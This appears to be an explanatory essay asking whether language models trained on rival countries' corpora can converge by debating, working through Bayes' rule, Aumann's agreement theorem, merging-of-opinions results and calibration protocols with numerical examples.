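# Can AI Systems Trained on Opposed National Corpora Reach Agreement by Debating?

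## What it means for opposed models to converge

A large language model is a program that generates text based on the text its developers trained it on. Rival countries often keep different accounts of the same war, border or massacre in their newspapers, schoolbooks and encyclopedias. If most of a model's training text comes from one country's media, institutions or language community (a *national corpus*), its answers about such events will tend to follow that country's account. In multi-agent debate, researchers make language models argue with one another, mostly in the hope of getting better answers. Economists and philosophers have long asked whether people who start from opposed beliefs and reason well must end up agreeing, and the same question now applies to models trained on opposed national corpora.

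### How a model comes by a prior

Developers build an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude in two stages. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* explains that in pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next after the opening of a document, such as a news article or a forum thread. The task does not require the predicted text to be true. If ten thousand articles in the corpus report that the northern army crossed the border first, the model will assign a high probability to "northern" in a similar sentence, because the next article would probably say the same. In the second stage, *post-training*, developers adjust the model to give the replies they prefer. They usually want helpful and accurate replies, and may also want replies that follow rules on political topics.

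In statistics, a *prior* is the set of probabilities that an agent assigns before it sees the evidence under discussion. *The persona selection model* explicitly describes language models in these terms. Pretraining produces a distribution over characters that the model can simulate, post-training updates that distribution by treating each training example as evidence about the assistant character, and the conversation so far shifts it again. Anthropic is unsure how complete this account is. The account is also more about who is speaking than about what is true, but the two are hard to separate in a national dispute, since a character who writes like one country's official press will probably repeat that press's factual claims.

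A model enters a debate with probabilities, stock answers and a tendency to trust some outlets over others. The term *training prior* covers all three as they stand after training, before the model receives the other side's arguments.

### Bayes' rule and five documents

A *likelihood* is how probable an agent thinks a piece of evidence is if a given claim is true. It expresses what the agent takes the evidence to show. A *posterior* is the set of probabilities the agent assigns after updating on the evidence. Bayes' rule connects the three, and it is easiest to use with odds, where a probability of 0.9 becomes 9 to 1. For a claim H and evidence E:

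$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)}$$

In words, the posterior odds are the likelihood ratio times the prior odds.

Suppose one model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the claim that the northern army crossed first, and another assigns 0.1. Both read the same five documents from a southern archive, and both treat each document as three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Each document therefore triples the odds. The five documents raise the first model's odds from 9:1 to 2,187:1, a probability of more than 0.999. They raise the second model's odds from 1:9 to 27:1, a probability of about 0.96. The gap between the two probabilities shrinks from 0.8 to less than 0.04.

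The believer's odds are still 81 times the doubter's, though, as they were at the start. The evidence left this difference in priors intact, but it moved both models' probabilities so close to the same end of the scale that the difference hardly matters.

The result depends on both models assigning the same likelihoods to the evidence. If the doubter's training prior includes a distrust of southern archives, it may treat the documents as equally likely whether the claim is true or false. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the doubter stays at 0.1 however many documents it sees. It may instead treat such documents as three times as likely if the claim is false, on the theory that a government with a weak case has more reason to plant papers. After five documents, its odds are then 1 to 2,187, or a probability of about 0.0005, while the other model is at 0.9995. Both models have followed Bayes'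 rule at every step. This is *entrenchment*, in which debaters end as far apart as they began, or further.

Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the documents are independent of one another, given whether the claim is true or false. If all five copy a single report, they count as one document, and the doubter should stop at 0.25.

### How far a model resembles a Bayesian agent

Current models can calculate how evidence should change a set of probabilities. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented small worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. They gave models the prior and the rules linking proteins to results, then compared the models' posteriors with the exact ones. Without a reasoning mode, the models' posteriors were badly wrong after a few experiments. When reasoning was switched on, recent models gave nearly exact posteriors.

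Earlier results in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) were less favorable. The study tested models that had only been pretrained, the largest with about 14 billion parameters. Larger models followed Bayes' rule more closely, but all of them updated too little. The best slope across model sizes was 0.48, where 1 would mean that a model shifted its log odds by as much as its own likelihoods implied. A doubter that moved by that fraction would reach only 0.61 after the five documents, so updating too little can look like persistent disagreement.

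The protein test leaves out the hard part of a national dispute, however, because Filbry and colleagues supplied the likelihoods, and nobody supplies them for a southern archive. In a second test, a game of twenty questions about animals, the likelihoods came from the model itself, and the best reasoning model stayed mostly consistent with them for up to ten questions. That is good evidence of internal consistency, but it doesn't show whether two models with different training would assign the same likelihoods.

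The comparison fits less well in assuming that a model stores one probability for each claim. The same researchers asked three models for probabilities on related forecasting questions and looked for Dutch books, sets of bets that lose money whatever happens, at prices the model has stated. A model that puts 0.6 on one outcome and 0.5 on the only alternative would pay 1.10 for a pair of tickets worth exactly 1. When the researchers asked the questions in separate chats, more than half of the scenarios produced a Dutch book in nearly every test. Within a single chat, the rate fell to 10 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in thirty for its smaller Gemma 4. The researchers conclude that the models can follow the rules of probability well enough but have no persistent common representation behind separate conversations. A debate can run inside one conversation, where the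 probabilities are fairly coherent, but a prior measured in one chat may differ from the prior in the next.

A model's answer can also change when it is asked the same question again. A Bayesian agent's probability should not drift in a predictable direction just because the agent has repeated its own answers. This condition is called the martingale property. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found violations of it and rejected the hypothesis that models learn from their prompts in a Bayesian way. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, have since narrowed that conclusion. When they had a small Llama model answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, its probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. They point out that settling does not prove coherence. But the early drift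 means that some of the movement in the first rounds of a debate may have nothing to do with the opponent.

*Clash of Languages* (2026) compared neutral passages that 11 models wrote in 16 languages with each model's own arguments for and against the same topics. The language of the prompt affected where the neutral passages fell between the two sides about three times as much as the choice of model did. This is likely because, as *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests, a prompt in a given language draws on the evidence and framings common in that language's share of the training text. For disputes between countries, those often follow each side's own narrative. One model may therefore have learned both national narratives and produce whichever one the prompt elicits.

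The instability varies with the model and the wording of the questions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested models on Swiss ballot questions in German, French, Italian and Romansh, and found that GPT-5.4 gave the same vote in all four languages 97.9 percent of the time, while Mistral's model did so 50 percent of the time. A yes-or-no vote is a coarse measure that can stay the same while the slant of a written passage changes, which may explain why the two results look so different. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that paraphrasing the Political Compass questionnaire eliminated a cross-language shift of more than two points on its economic axis for GPT-3.5, although other shifts remained.

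Mistral's model declined 42 percent of the Romansh questions. Its "yes" rate was 82 percent if refusals are dropped and about 48 percent if they count as "no". Neither figure shows what the model believes, because a refusal can come from a rule that developers added. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave ten models identical political requests set in China, in a foreign country or in a fictional one. Chinese-developed models refused the Chinese versions much more often. They also refused some plain criticism of the government along with calls to organize, although they could tell the two apart when asked. A keyword count in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) offers similar evidence: on nearly all of 99 heavily censored topics, the written reasoning of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 contained more of the sensitive terms than its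 final answer did. Post-training can therefore keep a model's stated position fixed throughout a debate, whatever probability the model would otherwise assign to the claim.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that models plausibly have degrees of confidence, but that the evidence is inconclusive and current methods might fail to track them even if they exist. A more modest approach, used in *BASIL* (2025), is to ask a model for its probabilities before and after it sees the evidence and compare the change with Bayes' rule, without assuming that the numbers match an inner state. Treating these reported probabilities as "beliefs" is enough for asking whether two models converge, provided that the language, wording and conversation stay fixed.

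### Debate, judgment and negotiation

Researchers use the word "debate" for different procedures. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies and found no accepted definition. Some early studies had the debaters work toward a common final answer, some let them finish without one, and some put a judge in charge.

In *peer debate*, models exchange arguments and each may revise its own answer. In *judged debate*, models argue for opposed sides and a third party decides. A judge can use the competing arguments to assess an answer it could not have checked alone. The debaters need not change their answers, so any verdict is the judge's. In negotiation, the parties look for terms that each can accept, and they can succeed without settling who was right.

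The debate literature covered by the survey provides limited evidence about models trained on opposed corpora. About four in five of the debate designs ran all the debaters on the same underlying model, so the debaters had the same training whatever roles the researchers assigned them. Among the designs with an explicit rule for reaching a result, 46 percent used a majority vote, which produces a group answer even if the minority hasn't changed its position at all, while only 21 percent required consensus.

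### What counts as agreement

*Answer agreement* means that the debaters end with the same stated answer. *Belief agreement* means that they end with the same or nearly the same probabilities. Models can reach either one without the other. If two models assign "yes" probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99, both will answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question, but models at 0.49 and 0.51 will give opposite answers despite nearly equal probabilities. A *joint text* is a statement or contract that both sides accept, although their beliefs may still differ. Two models could accept the sentence "fighting broke out along the border in spring" while assigning probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the claim that a particular side started it.

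Expressions of agreement are weak evidence of convergence. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) told debating models to be friendly or hostile and asked them to label how far they agreed with each other. Models told to be friendly labelled at least 70 percent of their replies "strongly agree", compared with fewer than 20 percent for those told to be hostile, yet over 90 percent of final answers matched the initial ones. Qian treats the label, the text of the reply and the change of answer as separate measurements, none of which alone establishes what a model believes.

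No kind of agreement guarantees truth. If the five archive documents are forgeries that both models accept, both end with confidence above 0.96 in a claim that may be false. Two models that learned the same myth agree on it before the debate starts. A joint text may be accurate merely because it leaves out everything in dispute.

### Four views and five questions

One view is that rational debaters must agree. It rests on a theorem by the economist Robert Aumann about agents with a *common prior*, meaning that they would hold the same probabilities if they had the same information. If such agents' posteriors for a claim are *common knowledge* (everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end), those posteriors must be equal. A second view accepts that priors differ and holds that enough shared evidence can overcome the difference, as it did for the doubter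 above. A third is that rational disagreement can last forever, because agents who read the same evidence differently can update without error and never agree. The fourth view is specific to language models. It holds that they follow influence, such as a majority or a confident tone, more than evidence, so whether they agree reveals little about the arguments.

Five questions divide these views.

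1. How far apart do national corpora set today's models? Where the gap is small, a debate has little to close.
2. Do models change position when nobody can check the answer? Movement there could come from good argument or from mere pressure, and the experiments have to separate the two.
3. Does a checkable answer bring debaters together? It should if shared evidence can overcome unlike priors. If influence dominates, a confident debater with the wrong answer should often win.
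4. Does different training change which arguments a model accepts? This is the question of the shared likelihood, and lasting rational disagreement is a live prospect only if training can drive likelihoods apart.
5. Can judges, mediators or bargaining produce agreement where argument alone fails, and is the result a change of belief or only a joint text?

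## The view that rational debaters must agree

Suppose two debaters put the chance that the northern army crossed first at 0.9 and 0.1, and each believes that the other is honest and reasons well. According to this view, at least one of them must change their estimate after hearing the other's. Each has to ask what the other must have seen to arrive at such a different number. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage that Econlib quotes, call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". On their account, learning that opinion can remove a disagreement even if nobody mentions any evidence.

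### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved a precise version of this claim. In his model, exactly one state of the world on a list of possible states is true, and the agents have a common prior over the list. Each agent has a *partition*, which divides the list into non-overlapping cells, and learns only which cell contains the true state. If an agent's cells are {1,2,3} and {4,5,6} and the true state is 2, the agent knows only that the state is 1, 2 or 3. Its posterior for an event is the fraction of that cell's prior probability that lies in states where the event occurs.

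A state describes everything relevant, including how the agents get their information. Aumann can therefore assume, without loss of generality, that each agent knows the other's partition. Agent 1 does not know what agent 2 observed, but knows what agent 2 would have observed and concluded in every possible state.

The theorem also requires the posteriors to be common knowledge, and each agent knowing the other's posterior is not enough. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states, a, b, c and d. Agent 1 can tell only whether the state is in {a,b} or {c,d}, and agent 2 can tell only whether it is in {a,b,c} or {d}. The event is {a,d} and the true state is a, so agent 1's posterior is 1/2 and agent 2's is 1/3. Each can work out the other's posterior, but the posteriors are not common knowledge, because agent 2 thinks the state might be c. If it were, agent 1 could not rule out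 d, and so would not know whether agent 2's posterior was 1/3 or 1.

The agents can end this disagreement just by announcing their numbers. When agent 2 announces 1/3, agent 1 learns nothing new, but both can now see that the state is not d. If the state were c, agent 1 would now announce 0. It announces 1/2 again, so agent 2 rules out c as well and moves to 1/2.

The procedure for finding exactly what is common knowledge starts with the true state and collects every state in agent 1's cell. It then adds every state that shares one of agent 2's cells with any of these, and repeats this step with each agent's cells in turn until the collection stops growing. An event is common knowledge exactly when it contains the whole collection. In the example, the collection grows to all four states, and agent 2's posterior is not the same in all of them, so it is not common knowledge.

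The proof is short. Call the final collection P, the common prior p and the event A, and suppose it is common knowledge that the agents' posteriors for A are q₁ and q₂. P consists of whole cells of agent 1, and agent 1's posterior is q₁ in every one of them. For each such cell P_j,

$$p(A \cap P_j) = q_1 \, p(P_j), \quad \text{and adding up the cells gives} \quad p(A \cap P) = q_1 \, p(P).$$

P also consists of whole cells of agent 2, so the same addition gives p(A ∩ P) = q₂ p(P). Therefore q₁ = q₂. Each agent's number is an average over the same set of states with the same weights. Aumann calls the result mathematically trivial once the framework is in place.

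The last step works only because both equations contain the same p. If the agents had different priors, q₁ would be the probability of A given P under one prior and q₂ the probability under the other, so the two could differ.

### How talk produces agreement

Aumann's theorem covers agents whose posteriors are already common knowledge. John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis showed in "We Can't Disagree Forever" (1982) that posteriors become common knowledge through ordinary turn-taking. In the procedure, as restated in *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023), the agents take turns announcing their posteriors. After each announcement, the listener discards every state in which the speaker would have announced a different number, then recalculates their own posterior.

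In one example, there are nine equally likely states. Agent 1 has the cells {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9}. Agent 2 has {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {9}. The event is {3,4} and the true state is 1.

| Announcement | States it rules out | States still possible for anyone listening |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Agent 2: 1/2 | 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Agent 1: 1/3 | 4 | 1, 2, 3 |
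| Agent 2: 1/3 | none | 1, 2, 3 |

Agent 1 knows that the state is 1, 2 or 3. Only state 3 belongs to the event, so it announces 1/3. It would also have announced 1/3 from {4,5,6}, but 0 from {7,8,9}, so its announcement rules out states 7, 8 and 9. Agent 2 knows that the state is 1, 2, 3 or 4. Two of these belong to the event, so it announces 1/2. It would have announced 0 from {5,6}, the remaining states in its second cell.

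Agent 1 then repeats 1/3. Agent 2 learns from this repetition, even though agent 1 appears to have ignored its reply. If the true state were 4, agent 1 would have started with {4,5,6}, would have just seen 5 and 6 eliminated, and would now announce 1. Because it doesn't, agent 2 can rule out state 4, and its own posterior falls to 1/3. Had the true state been 4, the first two announcements would have been the same, but the agents would have ended up agreeing on 1.

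The process must stop because each informative announcement splits at least one cell, and a finite set of states can be split only finitely many times. When no announcement changes anything, the posteriors are common knowledge, so they are equal by Aumann's theorem.

Agreement can take a long time, however. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that, for any number of rounds, two rational agents can each keep repeating a different number for that long before one suddenly gives in. In one of their examples, an expert announces 3/4 every time, while the listener replies 1/4 twice and then accepts 3/4. In another, both agents announce 1/4 twice, in apparent agreement, before moving to 3/4. They build such conversations by adding states that make the speaker's number the same in every cell, so the listener learns nothing from hearing it.

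Their general result is that any finite sequence of announced probabilities could be the start of a rational conversation, except that if one agent announces 0 or 1, the other must agree immediately. This is because a claim of certainty amounts to a claim of proof.

The view that rational debaters must agree is hard to refute with a debate transcript. It is compatible with ten rounds in which neither model changes its answer, and with ten rounds in which the answers swing wildly. Testing it requires knowing the debaters' priors and information, which a record of their answers doesn't contain. The exception is that if one model announces certainty and its opponent doesn't adopt its answer, at least one of the two is not the kind of agent the theorem describes.

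### How many messages, and how much computation

Real debates end, so it matters how long agreement takes. In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked whether agreement might take too long or require too much calculation. He had suspected that it would, but found that the length of the conversation was not the obstacle.

Aaronson considers approximate agreement, in which the agents' estimates are within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ under their common prior. He proved that if they take turns announcing their estimates, 1/(δε²) messages are always enough. In one of his examples, two people should come within 1/4 of each other on a question about sea levels in 2100, with probability at least 3/4. By his formula, that takes at most 64 messages. This limit doesn't depend on how much the agents know.

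The proof keeps track of one quantity. Write E for an agent's estimate, which varies with the state of the world, and ‖E‖² for the average of its square under the common prior. If Alice sends message t to Bob, and they have not yet approximately agreed, then

$$\lVert E_{\text{Bob},\,t} \rVert^2 - \lVert E_{\text{Alice},\,t-1} \rVert^2 = \lVert E_{\text{Bob},\,t} - E_{\text{Alice},\,t-1} \rVert^2 > \delta\varepsilon^2 .$$

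The same holds when Bob replies. Each message raises the average square by more than δε², but an estimate between 0 and 1 can't have an average square above 1. The agents can therefore disagree for at most 1/(δε²) messages.

The agents don't have to send exact numbers. Aaronson imagines an onlooker who has the same prior and hears the whole conversation but has no private information. Each agent only has to report whether its estimate is well above, well below or close to the onlooker's, which takes two bits. The number of messages grows at the same rate as before, but the constant in his proof is 3,072, which would turn the 64 messages into almost 200,000. He didn't try to reduce the constant. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, have since obtained the 1/(δε²) bound from weaker conditions, without assuming a common prior.

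The probability in this guarantee is calculated from the agents' common prior, so if that prior is badly wrong about the world, their actual conversation may be one of the exceptions. Aaronson has shown only that both agents should expect to agree when the conversation begins, and he points out that real adversaries seldom do.

In his example of how strange this is, Bob thinks there is a 5 percent chance that someone will build useful quantum computers by 2050. Alice thinks it is 90 percent and is about to tell him. A person in her place would probably expect Bob's next estimate to be 10 or 15 percent. If Alice and Bob are the theorem's agents, she must expect it to be 90 percent on average. It might be 85 or 95, but she can't predict that it will be below 90. Anyone who expects a southern-trained model to move only slightly toward its opponent's view is already assuming that the theorem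 doesn't apply to it.

The calculations are much more demanding than the conversation. If a state of the world consists of n bits of information, a perfect Bayesian agent has to keep track of probabilities for up to 2ⁿ states. Aaronson instead assumes that each agent can calculate the quantity under discussion for any given state and draw random samples of the states either agent would consider possible, given what that agent knows. The agents also add a little random noise to each message, so that small sampling errors rarely make a visible difference. With enough samples, even a referee with unlimited computing power could hardly distinguish their conversation from one between perfect Bayesians.

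The number of samples doesn't grow with n, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is 262,144 for the sea-level question. Aaronson accepts that the method is not practical. Sampling is also a particular problem for opposed models. A model trained on the northern press would need accurate samples of what a reader of southern archives believes, but its training may have given it only a northern account of what southerners think.

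### Why agreeing does not mean pooling what both sides know

Suppose a northern archive holds a coded order that consists of one word, either "advance" or "hold". A southern archive holds the key, which shows whether the code swaps the two words. A model that has read only the order can't tell what it meant, and neither can a model that has read only the key, so both put the chance of an advance at 1/2. When they share their estimates, neither has a reason to change. They agree from the start, even though combining the order with the key would reveal the answer.

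An announced probability also leaves out how much evidence is behind it. Aumann illustrates this with two people who try to predict the next toss of a coin and think every possible bias equally likely. If one tosses it once and sees heads, and the other tosses it once and sees tails, their posteriors for heads are 2/3 and 1/3. If each knows that the other made a single toss, each can infer the other's result from the announced posterior, and both move to 1/2. But three heads in four tosses also give 2/3, and one head in four gives 1/3. When neither knows how often the other tossed the coin, each may reasonably give more weight to its own tosses at first. The announcements then have to continue until the posteriors match, but the theorem doesn't require them to reveal the number of tosses. Similarly, a model's 0.9 could come from several independent witnesses or from ten thousand articles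 that copied one army communiqué.

In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) measured how bad such an agreement can be. In their model, agents with different observations communicate before someone acts, and all receive the same reward. In an agreement protocol, each agent repeatedly announces the action it currently thinks best.

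In the two-agent version of one of their games, each agent receives a random number from 0 to 99 and must name the last two digits of the sum. A correct answer earns slightly less than 1 point, except 00, which earns a full point when correct. Whatever number an agent holds, every answer is equally likely to be correct, so the small bonus makes 00 the best guess. Both agents announce 00 immediately and never change their answer, and they are right once in a hundred games. If they had told each other their numbers, which takes about seven bits each, they would have been right every time.

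In general, if the best protocol needs C bits, agents can agree at once and still earn only about 2^(−C/2) out of a possible 1. Bedaywi and colleagues also prove that agents who reach lasting agreement can't earn much less than that. As an alternative, they give an efficient algorithm that designs a protocol for the particular game. The protocol's messages can be exponentially longer than the shortest possible ones, but their length doesn't depend on how many observations the agents could have made.

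Agreement can also be temporary. In another of their games, two agents receive numbers between 1 and k that are either equal or one apart, and have to decide which. The probabilities make "different" the better guess for an agent with a number in the middle of the range, and "equal" better at either end. If both announce "different", they learn that neither has 1 or k, so 2 and k − 1 become the new ends. They can both say "different" for many rounds before one agent's number becomes an end and that agent switches to "equal". The number of rounds before the agreement becomes permanent grows in proportion to k. If each agent had instead said whether its number was odd or even, two bits would have settled the question. An experimenter who stops a debate as soon as the answers match may stop it too early.

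Agreement is a better sign of knowledge when at least one agent's own information always improves on the best blind guess. In the sum game, neither number helps by itself, and the coded order is no help without its key. National archives probably do not usually have this problem, since a casualty list or a dated order tends to be informative without the other side's papers. Models in a debate can exchange documents as well as probabilities. If they do so fully and honestly, they come close to pooling their information, and their agreement better reflects what they jointly know.

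### Whether a corpus is only information

All of these results assume a common prior, and models trained on different corpora do not obviously have one. Aumann attributes the assumption to the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that people who had always received exactly the same information would have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann was less certain, acknowledging that some people respect each other's opinions and still disagree heartily, which might count against Harsanyi. He didn't think this was conclusive, because such people may suspect each other of systematic biases. But he also wrote that reconciling probabilities makes sense if people are implicitly exchanging information, but not if their priors differ innately.

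In a reply that Aaronson takes from Cowen and Hanson, defenders of the common prior argue that any difference between two people's priors must have a cause, such as their friends or their kindergarten teachers. Before that influence, the two people had the same prior. Their seemingly different priors are therefore posteriors, which they reached from the same prior through different experiences. Tracing the causes back far enough leads to conception, and to the question of whether DNA could encode a difference in priors. Even if it could, defenders ask how much confidence you should have in an opinion if you know that you would have held the opposite one with other genes.

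The argument looks stronger for models than for people, because a developer can return to a shared starting point. Two models can start with the same code and the same random initial weights, and if one is then trained on the northern press and the other on the southern press, every difference between them comes from the text. If their shared starting point counts as a deeper prior, each corpus is private information, and 0.9 and 0.1 are posteriors. Each model could also work out that it would have given the other's answer if the developer had swapped the corpora. By Aumann's theorem, the models should then agree once their posteriors are common knowledge.

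But the comparison only works if the models treat their corpora as evidence, and the strength of a report as evidence depends on what the source would have printed if the facts had been different. Suppose each country's press blames the other side with probability 0.9 if the other side crossed first, and with probability 0.8 if it didn't. Suppose also that the deeper prior contains these figures and puts even odds on which army crossed first. An agent that reads the southern press and finds the north blamed should multiply its odds that the north crossed first by 0.9/0.8, which raises the probability from 0.5 to about 0.53. An agent that reads the northern press and finds the south blamed should lower that probability to about 0.47. If the ten thousand articles in each corpus all follow an official line, they add nothing further. Agents who used their corpora as evidence would hardly disagree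 before the debate, and would meet at 0.5 after hearing which press the other had read.

So a gap between 0.9 and 0.1 needs some other explanation. The deeper prior may contain no such knowledge of how national presses behave, and a model that reads only one country's press has little chance to acquire it. In that case, 0.9 might be a reasonable posterior. Researchers could test this defence. It predicts that if two models learn what each other was trained on, and the deeper prior treats both presses alike, their answers should move close together even if neither presents a new fact about the border.

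The other possibility is that training is not the kind of updating the defence requires. Two models could learn to predict text perfectly, agree about what northern and southern papers each print, and still not share an opinion on who crossed the border. On Anthropic's account of post-training, the examples are evidence about the character the model should play. A developer who trains a model to give the official answer, or to decline to answer, hasn't given it any evidence about the border.

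Aaronson makes a similar point about people. He writes that a Sunday school teacher is to some extent setting five-year-olds' priors over possible religions, rather than giving them evidence to update a prior they already share. He concludes that the common prior is a poor idealization for understanding where disagreement comes from. He thinks some priors are more rational than others, but doubts that there is exactly one rational prior.

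He sees no clear reason why a person's beliefs must derive from those they held as an infant. This objection has less force against two models with a documented common origin. He also finds nothing in physics, genetics or mathematics that would determine what the common prior is, and this objection applies fully to the models. One proposal gives higher probability to experiences that a shorter computer program could generate, but the length of the program depends on the programming language. For two models, the candidate prior is a set of random weights in a network whose design engineers chose for other reasons. Before training, the network produces nearly random text. It is hard to see why the two models trained from it should rely on it for their beliefs about the border, or why their disagreement would be irrational if they didn't.

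Hanson also argues that a rational agent should consider all the priors it might have had and not favor its own. Aaronson replies that calculating what you would believe under someone else's prior is different from believing it. Language models may be unusually good at the calculation, since one model can produce either national narrative depending on the language of the prompt. But this ability doesn't determine which narrative the model gives as its own answer.

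The regress therefore shows that two models can have a common starting point, but not that they got from there to 0.9 and 0.1 by updating on evidence. If any step was something else, they have different priors in the sense that matters for Aumann's proof. The theorem applies much more naturally to two copies of one trained model that have received different documents, because the copies share a training prior and the documents really are private information. This setup is also closer to what most debate researchers have built. It can test whether models exchange information well, but not whether debate can overcome the effects of training on opposed corpora.

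## The view that unlike priors can be overcome

If the two models in the border dispute have no common prior, Aumann's theorem doesn't guarantee that they will agree, but they may still do so. In the earlier example, five documents raised the doubter's probability from 0.1 to 0.96, regardless of where the 0.1 had come from. Statisticians and computer scientists have worked out how far such results extend when shared evidence or a record of past predictions takes the place of the common prior. Robin Hanson argues, more philosophically, that agents with different priors should examine how they got those priors.

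### Shared evidence

The statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the main result in "Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information" (1962). Two agents watch the same endless sequence of observations, such as coin tosses. Each has its own prior over the possible sequences and updates by Bayes' rule. After n observations, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same future event is dₙ. It is 0 if they agree about everything still to come, and 1 if one agent is certain of something that the other is certain won't happen.

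Suppose that neither agent gives probability zero to anything the other thinks possible. Let dₙ be the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event after both have seen the same n observations. Blackwell and Dubins showed that each agent must then assign probability 1 to dₙ shrinking to zero as n grows.

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture from an open-source economics teaching project, gives a proof that follows a single ratio. Let Zₙ be the probability that agent 1's prior gave to the first n observations, divided by the probability that agent 2's prior gave them. By agent 2's own probabilities, the expected next value of this ratio always equals its current value, and a ratio that behaves this way and can't go below zero must eventually settle at some value Z_∞. The disagreement depends on how far the ratio still has to move:

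$$d_n = \frac{E_2\big[\,|Z_\infty - Z_n| \;\big|\; \text{first } n \text{ observations}\,\big]}{2 Z_n}$$

Here E₂ is agent 2's expectation. As the ratio settles, the numerator goes to zero, but the zero-probability condition keeps the denominator from going to zero. Informally, once new observations no longer favor one agent's prior over the other's, the two agents must make the same predictions.

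Overcoming unlike priors can take a long time. QuantEcon simulated a skeptic who initially put the chance of heads at 1/9 and an optimist who put it at 8/9, then showed both a coin that lands heads 65 percent of the time. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differed by only about 0.01, but dₙ, which covers the entire infinite future, had fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23. Strictly speaking, the theorem applies to coins whose bias is drawn from one of the agents' priors. When QuantEcon drew 80 such coins from the skeptic's prior, the average gap was still 0.30 after 2,000 tosses. The gap closed most slowly for coins that almost never landed heads, because the optimist had thought such coins extremely unlikely.

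The zero-probability condition fails if we replace these two with an agent who is certain that the chance of heads is 0.30 and another who is certain that it is 0.75. No run of tosses can change either estimate. If three-quarters of the first million tosses are heads, the first agent still says 0.30 and regards the result as an extremely unlikely accident. The gap dₙ stays at 1 forever. The doubter in the border dispute also never changes their mind if they start at 0 instead of 0.1, because each document triples the odds and tripling zero gives zero. But a doubter who starts at one in a million passes even odds with the thirteenth such document.

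A language model doesn't automatically meet the condition by giving every possible next word a nonzero probability, because the condition is about endless sequences. The agents at 0.30 and 0.75 also think that every finite run of tosses is possible, but each rules out any long-run frequency other than its own. QuantEcon has a subtler example, in which two agents predict a series of independent measurements and expect slightly different averages. If their difference over the m-th measurement shrinks in proportion to 1/m, the condition holds. If it shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, it still approaches zero, but too slowly, and the agents never merge.

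Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe the condition as agreement on which events are possible. Over an endless sequence, this requires a great deal of agreement before the first observation, though it sounds undemanding. After studying what the condition does in the proof, they came to doubt the relevance of the result.

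The theorem's second limit, which matters more for national disputes, is that it covers only what both agents will eventually observe. Suppose the southern-trained model predicts that three-quarters of all archive documents will blame the north if the north crossed the border first, and a quarter will if it didn't. The northern-trained model predicts the reverse, because it treats planted papers as likely. The southern model starts with a probability of 0.9 that the north crossed first, and the northern model with 0.1. Both therefore give probability 0.9 to an archive in which three-quarters of the documents blame the north, and 0.1 to one in which a quarter do. Their forecasts about the documents are identical from the start, so these have already merged. Yet each document that blames the north moves the models further apart on whether the north crossed first.

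Blackwell and Dubins's condition fails here when the models' predictions include which side crossed the border first. The northern-trained model assigns positive probability to the north having crossed first and only a quarter of the papers blaming it in the long run, while the southern-trained model assigns that combination zero probability.

Even without this problem, the theorem requires an unlimited supply of evidence, and a debate supplies only a few pages. Unlike a coin toss, the army's crossing of the border can't be repeated to produce more evidence, and the archives hold only so many papers about it.

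Vovk (2023), in *Convergence of opinions*, proves a version that is useful when the agents don't merge. Two forecasters keep issuing probabilities for the entire future, and either their forecasts converge or at least one forecaster is discredited, meaning that somebody could bet at its stated odds and win unlimited money while risking only a fixed stake. At least one of the agents at 0.30 and 0.75 will be discredited, whatever frequency the coin shows. The agents still disagree, but an onlooker has a good reason to stop listening to one of them.

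### Track records

Collina and colleagues build agreement on records of this kind. A forecaster is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that it rains on 70 percent of the days for which it announced a 70 percent chance of rain. Anyone who has the forecasts and the weather can check this without knowing what prior the forecaster started from. In Collina and colleagues' protocol, the two parties are a human and a model, but nothing in it depends on that:

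1. A new question arrives, and each party sees its own information about it.
2. One party states a probability.
3. The other replies with its own probability, which can take the first one into account.
4. They take turns until two successive numbers are within ε of each other.
5. Both learn the true answer, and the next question arrives.

Each party must meet a condition the researchers call conversation calibration. In every round, among the questions on which a party heard a particular number from the other side and then gave a particular number of its own, its number must match how often the outcome occurred.

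Suppose that on each of 100 questions, the southern-trained model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the northern-trained model replies with 0.1. If the replies are conversation calibrated, the answer to ten of the questions is "yes". The southern-trained model must then change its estimates, or its record will show that it is badly calibrated, because repeating 0.9 every time would predict 90 "yes" answers when there are only ten.

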